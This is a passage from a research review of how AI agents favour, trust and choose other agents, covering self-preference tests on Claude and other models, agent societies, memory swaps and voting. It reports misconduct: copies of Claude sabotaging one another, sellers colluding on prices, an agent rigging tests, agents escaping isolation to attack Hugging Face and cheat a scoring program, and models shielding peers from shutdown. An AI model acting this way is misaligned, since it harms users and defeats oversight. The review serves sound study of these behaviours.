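| Stepped into an abusive conversation | 85 / 63 | 20 / 25 | 62 / 62 | 95 / 98 | 55 / 56 |

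Claude showed its preference mainly when it had resources to share, and Gemini mainly when it could offer comfort or help. When the models built experiments, only Claude was more protective of its own family, and the difference was modest.

In the first five rows, the other agent was a live model under its true name, so its behaviour could have affected the result as much as its name did. Grok agents asked for computing time in only 23% of sessions, compared with 86–100% for the others. The other four models also gave Grok less, about 11% of their jobs compared with 21% for other models. Grok may therefore have given little to Grok agents mainly because they rarely asked, rather than because it was biased against them. In the abusive conversations, where the victim's messages were the same under every name, Grok stepped in for Grok almost as often as for others, but it stepped in so often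 for all of them that a small bias would have been hard to see.

Gemini's preference similarly shrinks when compared with how other models behaved. Gemini comforted Gemini subagents 50 percentage points more often than other subagents. But the four unrelated models also comforted Gemini subagents more often, by about 22 points, so nearly half of the gap may come from how Gemini subagents behaved. Claude's preference in the budget setting barely shrinks under the same comparison. Claude paid for another Claude's items 24 points more often than for other agents' items, while the other four models favoured Claude by only about 2 points.

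Cassel and colleagues also tested whether the five models generally favour copies of themselves. Simple averages could mislead, because some models help almost everyone and some receive more help from everyone. They therefore compared the five same-model pairs with every other way of matching the five helpers to the five recipients, using each model once in each role. Of seven measures, only offers of help to a struggling peer differed significantly, at 20.0% for same-model pairs and 6.8% for the rest (p = 0.017), and correcting for the seven tests raises the p-value to 0.12. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that models in general favour copies of themselves, although some models do in some tasks.

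### Giving Claude false names for its peers

Cassel and colleagues ran 320 more sessions of the budget setting to separate the effect of the other agent's name from that of its behaviour. Claude always held the money. The other agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and Claude saw it labelled with either its true name or the other model's.

| Model the other agent ran on | Name Claude saw | Claude paid for its items |
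|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 26.3% |

Agents named Claude received money in 55% of sessions, and agents named GPT-5.5 in 21%. The model they actually ran on made almost no difference (37% for Claude and 39% for GPT-5.5). Claude rated the two models as about equally capable, so its expectations of their skill don't explain the gap between the names.

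It isn't clear how much of the 34-point gap is favouritism towards Claude and how much is bias against GPT-5.5, because no version of the test left the name out. In the main experiment, where the names were true, Claude gave money to Kimi in 35% of sessions and to Gemini in 30%, but to GPT-5.5 in only 15%, so the gap might have been smaller with Kimi as the rival.

Claude's preference didn't hold up in the abusive conversations, which also tested names alone because the victim's messages never changed. In the first run, Claude stepped in for victims named Claude 22 percentage points more often than for others. A second run with twice as many conversations per name found a difference of only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. Results varied widely even when the setup was identical. When the researchers reran the budget setting with two Claude agents, the share of sessions in which one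 paid for the other's items rose from 45% to 65%. Most of the same-model figures in the larger table come from 20 or fewer sessions each, so small gaps in it mean little.

Instructions about Claude's role could affect its sharing much more than the other agent's name did. In the test-capacity setting, Claude shared almost every time when the prompt made it responsible for dividing capacity among all the agents, and almost never when the prompt made it responsible for its own service. The name mattered most when the prompt barely described Claude's role. An operator who wants to prevent favouritism could therefore start by specifying whose interests the agent should serve.

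### How Claude reasons about its copies

Claude seldom gave the other agent's identity as a reason. When the other agent was also a Claude model, Claude acknowledged being influenced by this in 10% of transcripts and denied it in 3%. In 71%, it didn't mention the other agent's identity. The researchers could read only summaries of its reasoning, so they may have missed some mentions.

Those summaries still contained more than Claude's visible replies. In 40 further sessions between two Claude agents in the test-capacity setting, Claude referred to the other's identity in 21 of the summaries but in only one visible reply. According to its summaries, the shared identity influenced its decision in 14 sessions, and it gave away capacity in all 14. In one summary, Claude reasoned that "both parties are effectively me". In another session, Claude kept its capacity and rejected an appeal to their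 shared identity because such an argument "erodes role boundaries".

Hofstadter's argument for cooperation between copies doesn't justify this generosity, because it applies only when both copies face the same choice, and here the recipient has nothing to give. Claude could have had a better reason in the budget setting, where both agents buy supplies for one department. Giving up one of its own orders to fill eight of the other agent's may be good for the department. But that would be equally true if the other agent were GPT-5.5.

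Some evidence comes from games in which both players have a choice. Cassel and colleagues cite *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* by Kundu and colleagues (2026), which found that models were more likely to cooperate with models described to them as very similar to themselves. They also cite Potter and colleagues (2026), who found that frontier models would act to protect other models from being shut down.

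### Need, cost and size

Claude's willingness to help also depended on how distressed a peer sounded. In one test, Claude had just enough time to finish its own task when a peer posted a message about a difficult proof. The peer's profile named one of five models, and its message expressed one of five levels of distress. Claude almost never replied when the peer expressed moderate frustration or less. It replied 95% of the time when the peer said it had been stuck for hours and was getting frustrated, and every time when the peer also sounded exhausted and demoralised. This increase is far larger than any gap between model families that Cassel and colleagues measured.

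Whether Claude stepped into an abusive conversation also depended on how many other conversations it was told it would have to leave unreviewed. In three conversations, it always stepped in when that number was at most one, but did so 48% of the time when it was 30 and 18% when it was 200. These three were chosen because Claude's decisions about them depended on the number. In three others, Claude stepped in at least 80% of the time whatever the number.

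When Claude built experiments on other models, it showed more concern for larger ones. Across 66 open-weight models, the rank correlation between a model's size and the concern Claude expressed was 0.86. Claude learned the size only from the model's name, and adding its beliefs about the model's capability didn't improve the prediction of its concern. A preference for large models could partly explain a preference for Claude, but it wouldn't explain why Claude gave so much less to agents named GPT-5.5.

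In one longer session, agents could choose whom to address and showed no overall preference for models from their own company. Nine models, three each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, played separate copies of the video game *Pokémon Red* for about 36 hours and shared a chat channel. Of the messages addressed to a particular agent, 21.8% went to models from the sender's own company, compared with the 25% expected if agents had picked peers at random. Google's agents sent 622 of their 826 addressed messages to Claude Opus 5, which sent more than half of all addressed messages.

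## What agents do when left to interact freely

The *Pokémon* session is a rare case in which agents could choose whom to address and the researchers knew which company had made each agent's model. Testing whether freely interacting agents prefer others from their own model family requires both. In most such settings, either every agent runs on the same model or the data don't show which agents supported which. These settings can't be used to test for this preference, but they do show other things that bring agents together, including past conversations, a shared problem and a fast reply.

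### Lasting pairs among agents with no task

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put fifty agents in a small simulated society without assigning them a task. Each agent had a fixed persona and wrote its own memory. It could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces, and it woke whenever a notification arrived or 30 minutes passed without activity. The researchers ran the society ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total. All fifty agents ran on one model, Qwen3.5-122B, so none could favour a related model over an unrelated one.

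Almost every agent had contact with others in the first hours, but most pairs soon lost contact. A pair counted as lasting once it had been in contact for seven hours in a row. Each run produced an average of 81 lasting pairs out of a possible 1,225.

Some pairs formed in several runs, which could happen simply because certain agents have many partners every time. To account for this, Alisch and colleagues shuffled who was paired with whom in each run, while keeping each agent's number of lasting partners the same.

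| Runs in which the pair lasted | Pairs observed | Pairs expected after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 10 | 174 | 188.8 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 53.3 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 12.2 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 2.2 |

About eleven more pairs than expected lasted in at least four runs. This excess is statistically significant but small compared with the 544 different pairs that lasted in at least one run. For most of those pairs, the agents' sociability and chance events in a particular run seem to have mattered more than anything special about the pair.

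Agents with similar results on personality tests were no more likely to stay in contact, and similar persona descriptions had only a slight effect. Alisch and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in which agents chose partners from a list of candidates and their attributes, and strongly preferred similar ones. An agent choosing from a list can use only the attributes it shows, whereas these agents met through conversation. A model's name on a candidate's profile is also a listed attribute, so it too may matter less once agents have talked to each other.

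The researchers could partly predict which pairs of agents would last from their first two hours of contact. They scored the tone of each message by running it through a separate language model and reading emotions and traits from that model's internal activity. Pairs whose first messages expressed similar and unusually strong emotions were 1.24 times as likely as average to last. But how much the two agents talked in those hours was a better predictor. Given one pair that lasted and one that didn't, a prediction based mainly on how much they had talked ranked them correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 65% for tone. Adding tone to the prediction based on amount of talk made almost no difference.

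Reading another agent's public posts counted as contact, so some lasting pairs may have been a writer and a regular reader rather than two agents that had chosen each other.

How selective the agents were also depended heavily on the model, as the researchers found when they ran the same society on three others.

| Model running all fifty agents | Runs | Average number of lasting partners (out of 49) | Share of lasting contact with the top partner |
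|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 10 | 3.2 | 58% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 2.6 | 61% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 23 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 39 | 5% |

Llama 4 Scout agents were as choosy as the Qwen agents, but no pair of them lasted in four or more runs, though chance would have produced about two such pairs. The tendency of particular pairs to form again was therefore found in only one model, with one set of personas. Alisch and colleagues expect agents with a shared task or scarce resources to keep up more contacts, since agents with no goal have little reason to stay in touch with a partner that doesn't interest them.

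### Swapping memories and personas

Partner choice could come from an agent's persona or from its memories. To separate the two, the researchers took the final state of one run and swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, while leaving each agent's persona and account in place. Before the swap, Leonard's lasting partner was Mary and Jacquelynn's was Lakesha. The researchers then ran the society for another 24 hours, alongside an unchanged version for comparison.

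In the unchanged version, Jacquelynn sent 53 messages to other agents, all to Lakesha. With Leonard's memory, Jacquelynn sent 1,148, of which 37% went to Leonard's old partners and 10% to Lakesha. Mary's behaviour also changed, although nobody had altered Mary. Mary sent Leonard 574 messages in the unchanged version but none after the swap, and began writing to Jacquelynn, who now had Leonard's memories.

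With Jacquelynn's memory, Leonard still wrote only to Mary. Leonard's account continued to follow Mary's, so Leonard kept seeing and answering Mary's posts. An agent's choice of partner can thus depend on whose posts the platform shows it, even when its memory points to someone else.

In a separate continuation, the researchers swapped the two agents' personas but not their memories. They scored the effect of each swap from 0 (the agent behaves as it would have without the swap) to 1 (it behaves like the agent whose persona or memories it received). Swapping personas scored 0.54 for how active the agents were, about the same as swapping memories. But it hardly affected whether they posted publicly or wrote privately (0.13), which memory swaps changed almost completely (0.93). Memory swaps scored 0.32 on average for the choice of partners.

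These figures come from four agents with swapped memories and two with swapped personas, all in one run. The most active agent's partners also posted the most in public, so some of the apparent move towards them may have been a move towards whoever posted most.

A larger test used questionnaires and simulated tasks instead of live behaviour. The researchers swapped either memories or personas between each of twenty ordinary agents and one agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. Both kinds of swap moved the results about 60% of the way from one agent's to the other's, with memory having a slightly larger effect. Because every swap involved the same authoritarian agent, the relative effects of memory and persona might differ with another one.

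The results suggest that when agents share a model, the model alone is a poor predictor of which partners they will choose. Leonard and Jacquelynn ran on identical weights but had different partners, and much of that difference moved with their memories.

### Copies of Claude as reviewers and rivals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one experiment in which copies of Claude worked together and another in which they sabotaged each other. In the first, 45 agents running the same model searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They had identical instructions, shared a forum, and had to review one another's findings. A separate agent made the final decision on whether each reported flaw was real and new.

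The group running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, compared with 21 flaws and 6.5 million tokens for agents working independently. But about half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories where the independent agents had to look, and inside those directories the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results. The group's main advantage may have been its freedom to choose where to search, since its agents developed their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw.

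The experiment provides little evidence about whether copies review each other leniently. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the agents accepted one another's findings, and no reviewers came from another model family. The separate judge would also have removed many of the mistakes that a lenient reviewer let through.

In the hostile case, three copies of one model received incompatible instructions to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They retaliated by locking one another's accounts, shutting down one another's programs and planting code that seemed to come from a rival.

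Anthropic ran 120 four-hour conflicts per model, and the outcomes depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent locked the others out before relenting. Most of the conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. In many of the truces, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in.

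The agents fought even though they shared a model. Anthropic doesn't mention telling them that their rivals were copies, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done had they known. Hofstadter's argument should apply well to three copies in such similar positions, but it requires each to know that the others are identical.

Even when copies of a model settle a conflict, they can do so at their users' expense. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. The agent assigned to use Rust had looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

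Two games that Anthropic ran with Claude agents show that similar reasoning can lead to either cooperation or conflict. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to one another and settled on the same strategy, which led them all to defect at the same time and lowered their scores. In a pricing game, three to eight sellers each tried to maximise their own profit. They had agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they still matched each other's prices without one by watching the public listings. Neither game included agents from other model families, so unrelated models might have done the same.

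Groups of agents on one model can also fail to use what a single member knows. Anthropic gave groups of four a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each deciding fact was known to only one agent. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The failures would show a lack of trust only if agents shared what they knew and the others still preferred the apparent consensus. The agents may instead have kept quiet about what they knew.

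### Help between agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators read the agents' private reasoning as well as their messages.

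Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack joined in. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the results to be useful to the group and had a "general inclination to help their 'peers'".

The clearest signs of this inclination came from agents whose runs were nearly over. Some arranged for information about how their work was scored to reach the other agents after their own runs ended, which couldn't benefit them and might have hurt their own scores. One agent called this altruistic in its reasoning, according to METR's paraphrase. Another shared the information after noting that it had no use for it.

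Most of the help has other possible explanations, though. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so a general way to cheat the scoring program would have helped all of them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how that program worked. A few agents also traded favours, each offering a service only if the other did the same.

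Some agents also acted as recruiters, pressuring others that had little of their budget left to run experiments that might ruin the targets' own results. One recruiter argued that its target had nothing to lose because the scoring program would disqualify it anyway. But even the agent that first proposed sending back information about the scoring cancelled its own attempt shortly before finishing, because it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

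When agents looked for close collaborators, they often chose others with the same task. Some formed teams of what they called "exact duplicates". The agent that had set up the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task because it thought the newcomer had a larger budget and could take over the research.

Greenblatt reports that most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model and about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. No agents from another company were present, so the investigators could not test whether agents favor models from their own family. Sharing a model may still have made cooperation easier. Agents often understood very terse messages immediately, and METR suggests this was because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

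### Votes on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network whose members are AI agents. They write posts, comment on them and vote them up or down, so the site should be a good place to study endorsement. In two weeks of April 2026, Cha and Kim (2026) collected 184,203 posts and 465,136 comments there.

Moltbook releases only vote totals, so it's impossible to tell from the votes whether agents favour their own model family. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of the site's social network, notes that its data don't include who cast each vote. If agents running on Claude received 60% of all upvotes, that could be because agents of every family liked their posts, or because Claude agents cast 60% of the votes and supported only each other.

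Comments are more informative, since they show who replied to whom. With a reliable record of each agent's model, researchers could check whether agents reply to their own model family more often than its share of posts would predict. Such replies might still be weak evidence of a relationship. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that early activity on the site looked more like many agents reacting in parallel, with little engagement, than like sustained conversation. Alisch and colleagues' agents, by contrast, kept returning to a few partners, but their society had only fifty members, which probably made it much easier to meet the same agent twice.

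Votes and comments on Moltbook may also reflect the preferences of users rather than those of the models. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that the site's public records don't show how much agents decided for themselves and how much their users told them what to do.

One popular post on Moltbook announced that it would get a lot of upvotes and reach first place, and apologised for tricking agents into voting for it. Spinner and Illingworth recorded 26,729 upvotes and 124 downvotes for the post in *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*. Agents may have treated the announcement as an instruction, followed the votes already there, or acted on their users' orders. Any of these could have produced the same count, whatever model the post's author ran on.

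### Choosing suppliers in simulated markets

Agents that buy things for people have to choose between suppliers, which may also be agents. To study this, Microsoft built a simulated market, described in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where assistant agents deal with agents that offer services. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the market's search system worked perfectly, and their performance fell sharply as the market grew.

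Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, which gave a fast response an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as that of better quality. This result doesn't isolate the effect of price or show whether buyers prefer suppliers that run on the same model they do.

A buyer agent's preference for the first offer it receives can easily look like a preference for suppliers that run on its own model. Suppose two suppliers make equally good offers, and the buyer accepts whichever arrives first ten times as often as the other. If the supplier on the buyer's model replies first 70% of the time, it will win 0.7 × 10/11 + 0.3 × 1/11, or about 66% of the sales, even if the buyer never learns which model either supplier uses. An operator can remove this advantage by waiting for all the offers and showing them to the buyer in random order. If the buyer still chose the supplier on its own model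 more often than buyers on other models did, reply speed could not explain the difference.

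## How agents' choices differ from people's

Many experiments on agents borrow their designs from research on people, but few give agents and people the same task. For example, the models in Soffer and colleagues' study had a quite different task from the people in Abrams and colleagues' conformity experiment. Where researchers have asked people and models the same questions, the questions were mostly about choosing or trusting people, so the results apply to how agents choose one another only by analogy.

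### Choosing friends and colleagues

People tend to connect with others who resemble them, with friends of their friends, and with those who are already popular. In *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2025) tested whether language models do the same. In one simulation, each of fifty agents read other agents' hobbies, locations and favourite colours, then chose up to five of them to connect with. Agents on every model preferred those similar to themselves, and a shared favourite colour mattered about as much as a shared hobby. A shared lucky number mattered much less.

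The researchers then used real networks: Facebook friendships at three American colleges, phone calls in Andorra, and calls and texts within a company. They removed one of a person's real contacts, and a model playing that person picked a new contact from a short list. To work out what drove the choices, they assumed that the chance of picking a candidate is proportional to

popularityᵃ × similarityᵇ × shared friendsᶜ

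and estimated the three exponents. If b is 1, a model is twice as likely to pick a candidate who is twice as similar as an otherwise identical rival. If b is 2, it is four times as likely, and if b is negative, it prefers people unlike itself.

Similarity was usually the strongest influence on friendships, but not for every model. An earlier version of the paper, *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024), gives the weights for one college. GPT-4o mini's weights were 2.13 for similarity, 0.44 for shared friends and 0.34 for popularity, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were about equal, at 0.55 for similarity, 0.55 for shared friends and 0.46 for popularity. In the company network, every model had a negative weight for similarity, because ordinary employees preferred to connect with managers.

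To compare these habits with people's, Papachristou and Yuan gave the same surveys to American adults and five models. A hundred adults imagined being a student choosing a friend, and 103 imagined being an employee choosing a professional contact. Each participant saw three candidates and was told how many friends each one had, how many friends they had in common, and how similar the candidate was to the participant.

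The three factors had the same order of importance for people and for the models. This is weak evidence of similarity, since three factors can be ordered in only six ways. The predicted choices are better evidence, as they usually differed by less than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the difference would be 0.10 if people picked the three candidates 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and a model picked them 60%, 25% and 15% of the time.

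People's answers varied much more than the models' did. Each model's answers were close to one another, and the models agreed with each other more than with people. Some of this follows from the study's design, because asking one model a hundred times is more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people. The comparison is still the right one for anyone who plans to run a hundred copies of a model.

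The models in these experiments played people choosing other people. When agents in Alisch and colleagues' study met through conversation instead of reading a list of traits, similarity in personality hardly affected who stayed in contact.

### Trusting other people

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison using the trust game. It gave 53 human personas to each of several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models have since replaced. Each persona could send part of $10 to another player. People in an earlier experiment had sent $5.97 on average. Most GPT-4 personas sent more, and most personas on one version of GPT-3.5 sent less.

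When the receiver could return money, GPT-4 sent about as much as people did, but apparently more from generosity than from trust. When the receiver couldn't return anything, people sent $3.60 instead of $6.00, so the hope of a return accounted for $2.40. GPT-4 sent $6.30 instead of $6.90, a difference of only 60 cents. Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's trust closely resembles people's, but these amounts suggest a weaker match.

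The agents also trusted human players somewhat more than other agents. This may be because they were playing human characters, which put them in the same group as the human players. By contrast, Soffer and colleagues told their models that they were AI, and those models followed an AI majority more often than a human one.

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared 1,000 people with five newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each read a description of a person and then made one of five decisions, such as how much to lend a business owner or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions varied the person's competence, kindness and integrity, along with age, gender and religion.

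Models and humans both gave more trust to people with better traits, but the models usually reacted more strongly. Describing a manager as highly competent rather than less competent raised the models' scores by 3.58 points on average and the humans' by 1.57. The table shows how closely trust followed the person's integrity in each decision, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

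| Decision | Correlation with integrity, five models | Correlation with integrity, people |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a senior manager | 0.62 to 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Lending to a business owner | 0.25 to 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Donating to a non-profit | 0.09 to 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Travelling with a guide | 0.39 to 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Hiring a babysitter | 0.66 to 0.86 | 0.43 |

Lerman and Dover conclude that models are more extreme and more consistent than people. The figures support this for loans, donations and babysitting, but people's trust in managers and guides followed integrity about as closely as the models' did. The researchers also note that they ran each model many times, while each human answer came from a different person, so some of the variation in people's answers is disagreement between people.

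People also tended to form one overall impression, so someone who seemed competent seemed kind and honest too. The models judged the three traits more separately, which could help in choosing a code reviewer, because a friendly manner is a poor guide to skill.

In some decisions, the models showed stronger and more consistent biases than people did. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman with the same description, and some gave more to older or Jewish applicants. However, the study averaged about 1,700 runs per model for each decision and only about 200 people. Even if people's answers varied no more than the models' did, a bias in people would need to be about three times as large to be equally easy to detect.

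### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

One study of very large groups compares agents with people only by analogy. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) formed groups of up to 1,000 agents, all running the same model, and assigned half of each group one meaningless option and half the other. A program then picked agents one at a time, showed each a list of the others' current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, no instruction to agree and no reward for agreeing. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

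Most models tended to pick the more popular option. Their behaviour roughly fitted one formula, in which an agent picks the first option with probability

½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here, m is the first option's share of the group minus the second's, and β is what the researchers call the majority force. If the group is split 60–40 in favor of the first option, m is 0.2. An agent then picks the first option 50% of the time if its β is 0, 60% if its β is 1, and 77% if its β is 3.

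When β is 1, agents choose the leading option roughly in proportion to its share of the group, so a small lead tends to stay the same size. When β is above 1, they choose it more often than its share would predict, and the lead grows.

Larger groups need a stronger pull toward the majority (β) to reach complete agreement. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). The expected number of dissenters in a group of N agents is therefore about N × e^(−2β), which drops below one when β exceeds (ln N)/2. That threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

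Groups of 50 agents reached full agreement in every run on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, and in no run on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The largest group that could reach agreement was estimated at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well within its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group size in the study.

The phrase "beyond human scale" refers to Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. De Marzo and colleagues didn't give people the same task. People who can see everyone's choices on a list don't need relationships with one another, so groups of many more than 200 people might also reach agreement. Öz (2026) urges similar caution in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, because people coordinate through relationships, institutions and shared goals that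 the experiment left out.

### Groups of people and agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents played forty rounds of a description game together in groups of 24. In each round, randomly paired players separately wrote one sentence each about the same abstract shape, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Both players earned more for a higher score. Players knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs were in the group.

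Before any contact, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's. All the agents ran on the same model, so agents running on several models might give less similar descriptions.

The agents also changed their wording less than people did over the forty rounds. When a group of agents starts with similar wording and changes it little, everyone else has a stable wording to adopt. When agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved towards the agents' initial wording more than the agents moved towards people's.

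Agreement at the end of the game rose and fell with the share of agents.

| Share of agents in the group | Number of people | Final similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

Chen and colleagues infer that a few agents help people agree, a moderate number hinders agreement, and a large majority leads the group to the agents' own wording. But the numbers of people imply that the study ran only one group of 24 for each share of agents. Because players in a group influence each other, one unusual group could have produced the drop in agreement at moderate shares, even though the drop is highly significant in the statistical tests.

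The wording that groups agreed on also varied with the number of agents. The group with the fewest agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with the most used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People in that second group agreed less with the final description, even though they had adopted it. They seem to have gone along with the wording because it was common, not because they thought it was good, though this result comes from only six people.

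### What stands behind an endorsement

These experiments measure how agents and people choose. How far an endorsement can be trusted also depends on who gives it and what they stand to lose. Most of the differences between people and agents in this respect are inferred from argument or from how developers build agents.

| | People | AI agents | Basis for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | Have their own | Usually serve a user or operator | Mostly argued, though changing Claude's stated role did change how much it shared |
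| Reputation | Follows them between dealings | May belong to an account, a model or nothing | Argued |
| Cost of a mistake | They often bear part of it | The user or operator usually bears it | Argued, though adding a cost in points games made agents less swayed by labels |
| Experience | Differs from person to person | Copies share their training | Measured, in shared errors and similar first answers |
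| Memory | Continues, imperfectly | Lasts only if the software stores it | A matter of design, with measured effects on trust and partner choice |
| Number | One person can't be duplicated | An operator can start more copies | A matter of design, with proven effects on voting rules |

An endorsement can be more informative when the endorser has a reputation to lose. Suppose half of all code changes are good. A careful human reviewer with a reputation to protect approves 80% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones, so a change the reviewer approves is good 89% of the time. An agent with nothing to lose approves 95% of the good changes and 60% of the bad ones, so a change it approves is good only 61% of the time.

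These rates are invented, and an agent could well be stricter than a person. Training can make a model careful even if it has nothing to lose, and people also approve work without reading it. The argument is only that an agent's strictness has to come from its training or instructions, because what it approves may not affect its future dealings.

An operator could give agents reputations by recording how their past endorsements turned out. It would then have to decide what each record is attached to. If the record is attached to one session, it disappears when the session ends. If it is attached to the model, one copy's mistake counts against every other copy, including copies with better instructions or tools. Among people, the person who makes a mistake is usually the one whose reputation suffers.

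These differences are matters of degree. A lawyer votes at a shareholder meeting on a client's instructions, and one person can write reviews under several names. The main difference is that such arrangements are easier to set up and more common among agents.

### What a vote by agents expresses

A vote can reflect a preference, an estimate of what is true, or imitation of other voters. It is often harder to tell which when the voter is an agent than when it is a person.

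*Opinion dynamics* (2025) gives the example of a parliament in which AI agents represent the members. Agreement among such agents could be useful but could also have side effects, such as decisions that people find hard to understand. Suppose an agent supports a farm subsidy because its member wants one, then switches because most other agents oppose it. The parliament may then reach agreement even though no member has changed their mind.

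Voting theory usually takes each voter's preferences as given. When the voters are AI agents, whoever writes their instructions can set their preferences, and whoever pays for the computing can decide how many of them vote.

When agents vote on a question of fact, each vote is an estimate of the answer. The jury theorem assumes that voters' errors are independent, but copies of the same agent tend to make the same errors, even if they never see each other's votes.

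Imitation also makes agreement weaker evidence of which option is better. De Marzo and colleagues started every group with an exact tie between two options, yet some groups ended in unanimity. A result of 1,000 to 0 therefore showed only which option had happened to pull ahead. In a press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (AlphaGalileo), De Marzo's university warns that agents can agree completely on a wrong decision. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes two follow-up preprints in which agents conformed to wrong answers and unsafe values.

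The names of the options can also sway the result. When De Marzo and colleagues called the options "yes" and "no", models preferred "yes" so strongly that randomly swapping the names during the run didn't remove the bias. The researchers used single letters instead. In a real vote, whoever words the proposal could gain an advantage. Many voting rules treat the options alike, but no counting rule would correct that advantage.

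An operator can find out what an agent's vote reflects by changing one input at a time. If new instructions about whom the agent serves change its vote, the vote at least partly reflects a preference. If new evidence changes it, the vote is partly an estimate, and if only the other agents' votes change it, the agent is imitating them. Collecting every vote before showing any of them prevents direct imitation, but it can't make copies of the same agent independent.

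Testing one agent alone isn't enough to predict how a group will vote. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, cite earlier work in which groups of three models made more utilitarian moral judgments than single models did.

### The case that agents mostly copy people

Language models learn from human writing, so their choices may largely reproduce human ones, and the differences above may be mostly of degree. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* supports this view with simulations of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The agents discussed political issues and formed their own social networks. Similar agents clustered together, and their opinions polarised in ways that matched studies of people.

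The other comparisons also offer some support. Papachristou and Yuan's models preferred similar friends but sought out managers at work, as people did in the survey. Lerman and Dover's models generally trusted people more if they seemed competent and honest.

This is a good explanation of agents' average choices, at least when they play people. It is weaker evidence about agents acting as themselves, because a prompt that describes a student looking for friends is a request for a human answer. The models' training data may also include descriptions of the experiments. Lerman and Dover raise this concern about their manager scenario, which closely follows published research. They added the other four scenarios partly to address it.

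Even if each agent chooses as the typical person would, a group of agents can choose differently from a group of people. Suppose 60% of people would choose reviewer A and 40% would choose reviewer B. An agent that always chooses A agrees with most people. But a hundred people with one job each would send about forty jobs to B, while a hundred copies of the agent would send none. B would get no work and build no record, and if A had a blind spot, it would affect all hundred jobs.

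Users may not want agents to copy people's habits. In the earlier version of their paper, Papachristou and Yuan question whether assistants should have these habits, since people's networks partly reflect human limits. Someone with time to meet only a few candidates has good reason to start with friends of friends, but an agent that can read a thousand profiles and test the best twenty has much less need of that shortcut.
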